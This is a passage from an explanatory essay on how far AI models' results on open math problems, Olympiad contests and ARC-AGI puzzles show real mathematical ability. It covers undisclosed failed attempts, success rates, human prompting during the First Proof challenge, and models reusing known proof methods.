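djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This gives no support to the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, which a program can look for by generating many candidates and checking each one. In a large OpenAI release in October 2026, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement by argument, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A general proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many, so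 a program cannot produce one just by checking individual cases.

### Failed attempts

A list of solved problems does not show how many others the model failed to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where there had been no progress for at least a decade. The solutions cost about $2,000 in computing, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%.

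For its October release, OpenAI did publish how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. A complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results.

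Nobody can guess a long proof, so the 6% isn't comparable to a score on a multiple-choice test, where it would be worse than guessing. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where earlier mathematicians could not exclude them. Open problems are also ones that experts have tried and failed to solve, and some may be beyond any existing method. The 6% therefore shows that nobody should rely on this model to settle a given open problem, but the model could still be very reliable at proving easier theorems.

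The success rate also depends on which problems the tester chooses and how much computing each attempt may use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used for the October results at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. The failed attempts may have used a different amount.

A tester can avoid these uncertainties by fixing the problems and the budget beforehand. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. For another collection of unsolved problems, it wrote programs that check proposed solutions, so marking does not depend on a person or another language model.

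First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used ten research problems whose setters had solved them but never published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running a model on all ten. The Stack reports that the model may have solved five, but that researchers had prompted it along the way without keeping clear records. The challenge forbade such help. The challenge's design excluded memorised answers and disclosed every failure, but OpenAI's result still doesn't show what the model could do by itself.

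Repeated attempts at a single problem would show whether success was a fluke. OpenAI ran such a test on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats an unconfirmed success rate of about 48% per attempt for an unreleased model. If that figure is right, and the model had not trained on the published proof, its success was not a fluke.

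### New contest problems

Contest organisers set new problems every year and keep them secret until the day of the contest. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems for school students. Dawn reported that an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of them in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them.

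A model that attempts new Olympiad problems before their solutions circulate cannot have memorised the answers. But developers can train on decades of past problems with public solutions, so the new ones are held-out examples of a very familiar kind. Contestants also know that a strong student could solve each problem in a few hours, whereas someone working on an open conjecture may not know whether to try to prove or disprove it.

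Six problems are a small sample. A system that solved 61% of such problems would solve all six about one time in twenty. The companies also announced their own scores, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* notes that they were the first AI labs to do so that year. A lab whose model did badly could choose not to announce its score. The improvement since 2025 is still hard to dismiss, especially alongside the results on open problems, which are usually much harder.

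### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, are meant to make the task itself new. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge, and people find many of them easy. Unlike open problems, they therefore test whether a solver can pick up a new rule from very few examples when years of study are no help.

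Training can make the format of a problem familiar even when the answer is unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% when it used far more computing. François Chollet, who devised the test, reported that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The unpublished puzzles had their own rules, so o3 could not have solved them by repeating memorised answers, but it had already seen puzzles of this kind. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

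### Reciting answers and reusing methods

Language models have solved open problems, so they can do more than repeat answers from their training data. The evidence partly supports a weaker claim, that they only reuse methods they learned there. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model behind the unit distance proof "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The tools in the proof already existed, but applying them to this problem was new.

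In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his own tricks in two of the October solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a published paper, so the model may well have learned it there. But he considers the two problems about as far apart as problems can be, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they use again and again.

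Reusing a known method should not disqualify a success, since most human mathematics does the same. To solve an unfamiliar problem with a known method, a mathematician has to recognise that the method applies, adapt it and complete the argument without a mistake. The models could not have copied these steps from stored text, because nobody had yet connected these methods to these problems. A sceptic could still demand a method with no precedent, but would have to explain how to recognise one and hold people to the same standard.

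An ability gained by training on mathematics is therefore still real, but the training limits what the successes show. A theorem that nobody had proved is a held-out example, but these models have been trained heavily on proving theorems. Their success is good evidence of a broad ability within mathematics, because the solved problems come from many fields and need different methods. It is not evidence that the models are equally good at diagnosing illnesses or solving murder mysteries, and it does not show which stage of training produced the ability.

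A tester also cannot safely assume that a model that solves hard problems will solve easy ones. A person who refuted a famous conjecture would almost certainly be good at ordinary algebra, because people learn the easier skills first. Models' abilities can be less even. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested that their mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time.
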